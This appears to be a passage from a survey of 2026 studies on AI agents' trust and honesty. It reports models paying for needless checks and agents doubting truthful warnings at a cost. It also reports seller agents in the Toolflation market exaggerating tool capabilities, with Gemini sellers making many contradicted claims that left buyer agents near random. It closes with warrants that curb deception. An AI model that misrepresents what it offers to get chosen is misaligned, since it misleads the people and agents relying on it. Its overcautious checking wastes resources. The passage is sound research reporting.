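Newer models also pay for checks they don't need. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test either of two collaborators before starting work, knowing that one of the two might later be replaced. In 32 of the scenarios, testing wasn't worth the price, but six models often tested anyway. A Gemini model did so in 26 of the 32, and a Sonnet model in 29.

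Of the 108 needless tests, 107 were on the collaborator who was certain to stay. Testing this collaborator makes some sense, because what a model learns about them remains useful, but the test cost more than the information was worth. In 17 scenarios, neither test could have improved later decisions even if it had been free. The waste can be small. In a case where one model skipped the test and six ran it, testing raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262, about 2.5 percent.

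Doubting a true claim can do more harm than checking it. In the game in *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and the others have to decide whether to believe its warnings. In 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, 44 percent of the agents who voiced doubts entered the deadly room, compared with 21 percent of those who didn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75 and 10 percent. These doubts don't seem to come mainly from agents defending a plan that already assigned them to the deadly room. Only 15 of the 237 listeners were in that position, and they doubted the warning less often than the rest.

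This comparison includes only honest runs, so doubt is always a mistake in it. Doubting every warning may be right if informed agents lie often enough. The result does show how much doubt hurts an agent when the speaker is telling the truth and nobody can check.

### Markets where agents write the descriptions

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, examined a market in which buyers couldn't check anything before they chose. They took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran each on 30 products or accounts to see which of 360 questions it could answer. An AI agent then wrote each tool's description in up to 300 characters. The agent could see what its own tool returned, all the competing descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often. The buyers were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex,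 which saw only the descriptions.

Sellers running on all five models tested claimed more and more for their tools, including that the tools returned data they usually didn't. The exaggeration was mild with four of the models. Their final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, and buyers still mostly found working tools. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash made 4.7 such claims per description on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, and copied the wording of whichever tools were selling best.

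| Platform | Buyers' success with the original descriptions | After the Gemini sellers' rewriting | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 89% | about 30% | 28% |
| Instagram | 77% | 40% | 35% |

Once the descriptions all claimed much the same, they gave buyers almost no information, and buyers relied instead on a tool's position in the list. In 25% to 40% of choices, they picked tools that could answer almost nothing.

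Tang and colleagues deliberately removed most of the protections buyers might have had. They hid vendors' names and sales figures, and ended each session at the first choice, so a buyer could neither try a second tool nor learn from a bad one. Real buyers would often have some of these protections. But no seller had instructions to deceive, and under the same instruction four models exaggerated mildly while the fifth made the market useless. This is a good reason to test a model as a seller before using it as one.

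A market can also let buyers check claims after the sale. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers and buyers using GPT-4o, an older model. Sellers chose both a product's real quality and the quality they advertised. In one version, buyers had only ratings to guide them. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with a *warrant*, which is money held as a guarantee. A buyer who found the claim false could pay a fixed fee to challenge it and collect the money.

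A false claim backed by a warrant saves the seller the difference in production cost between high and low quality, but risks the stake. It is unprofitable if

$$\text{chance of a challenge}\times\text{stake}>\text{saving in production cost}$$

If low quality saves a seller 4 and the stake is 10, buyers need to challenge more than 40 percent of false claims to make lying unprofitable. They have a reason to challenge a false claim whenever the stake is larger than the fee. An honest seller loses nothing by posting the stake.

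Lei and colleagues found that sellers exploited the ratings-only system, and that warrants reduced deception and left the market as a whole better off, even when sellers were under financial pressure. Warrants work only for claims that a buyer can check after the purchase, so they would help with a car's service record but not with how comfortable the ride feels. They are also voluntary, so a dishonest seller can advertise high quality without one and will still make sales unless buyers treat the missing warrant as a bad sign.
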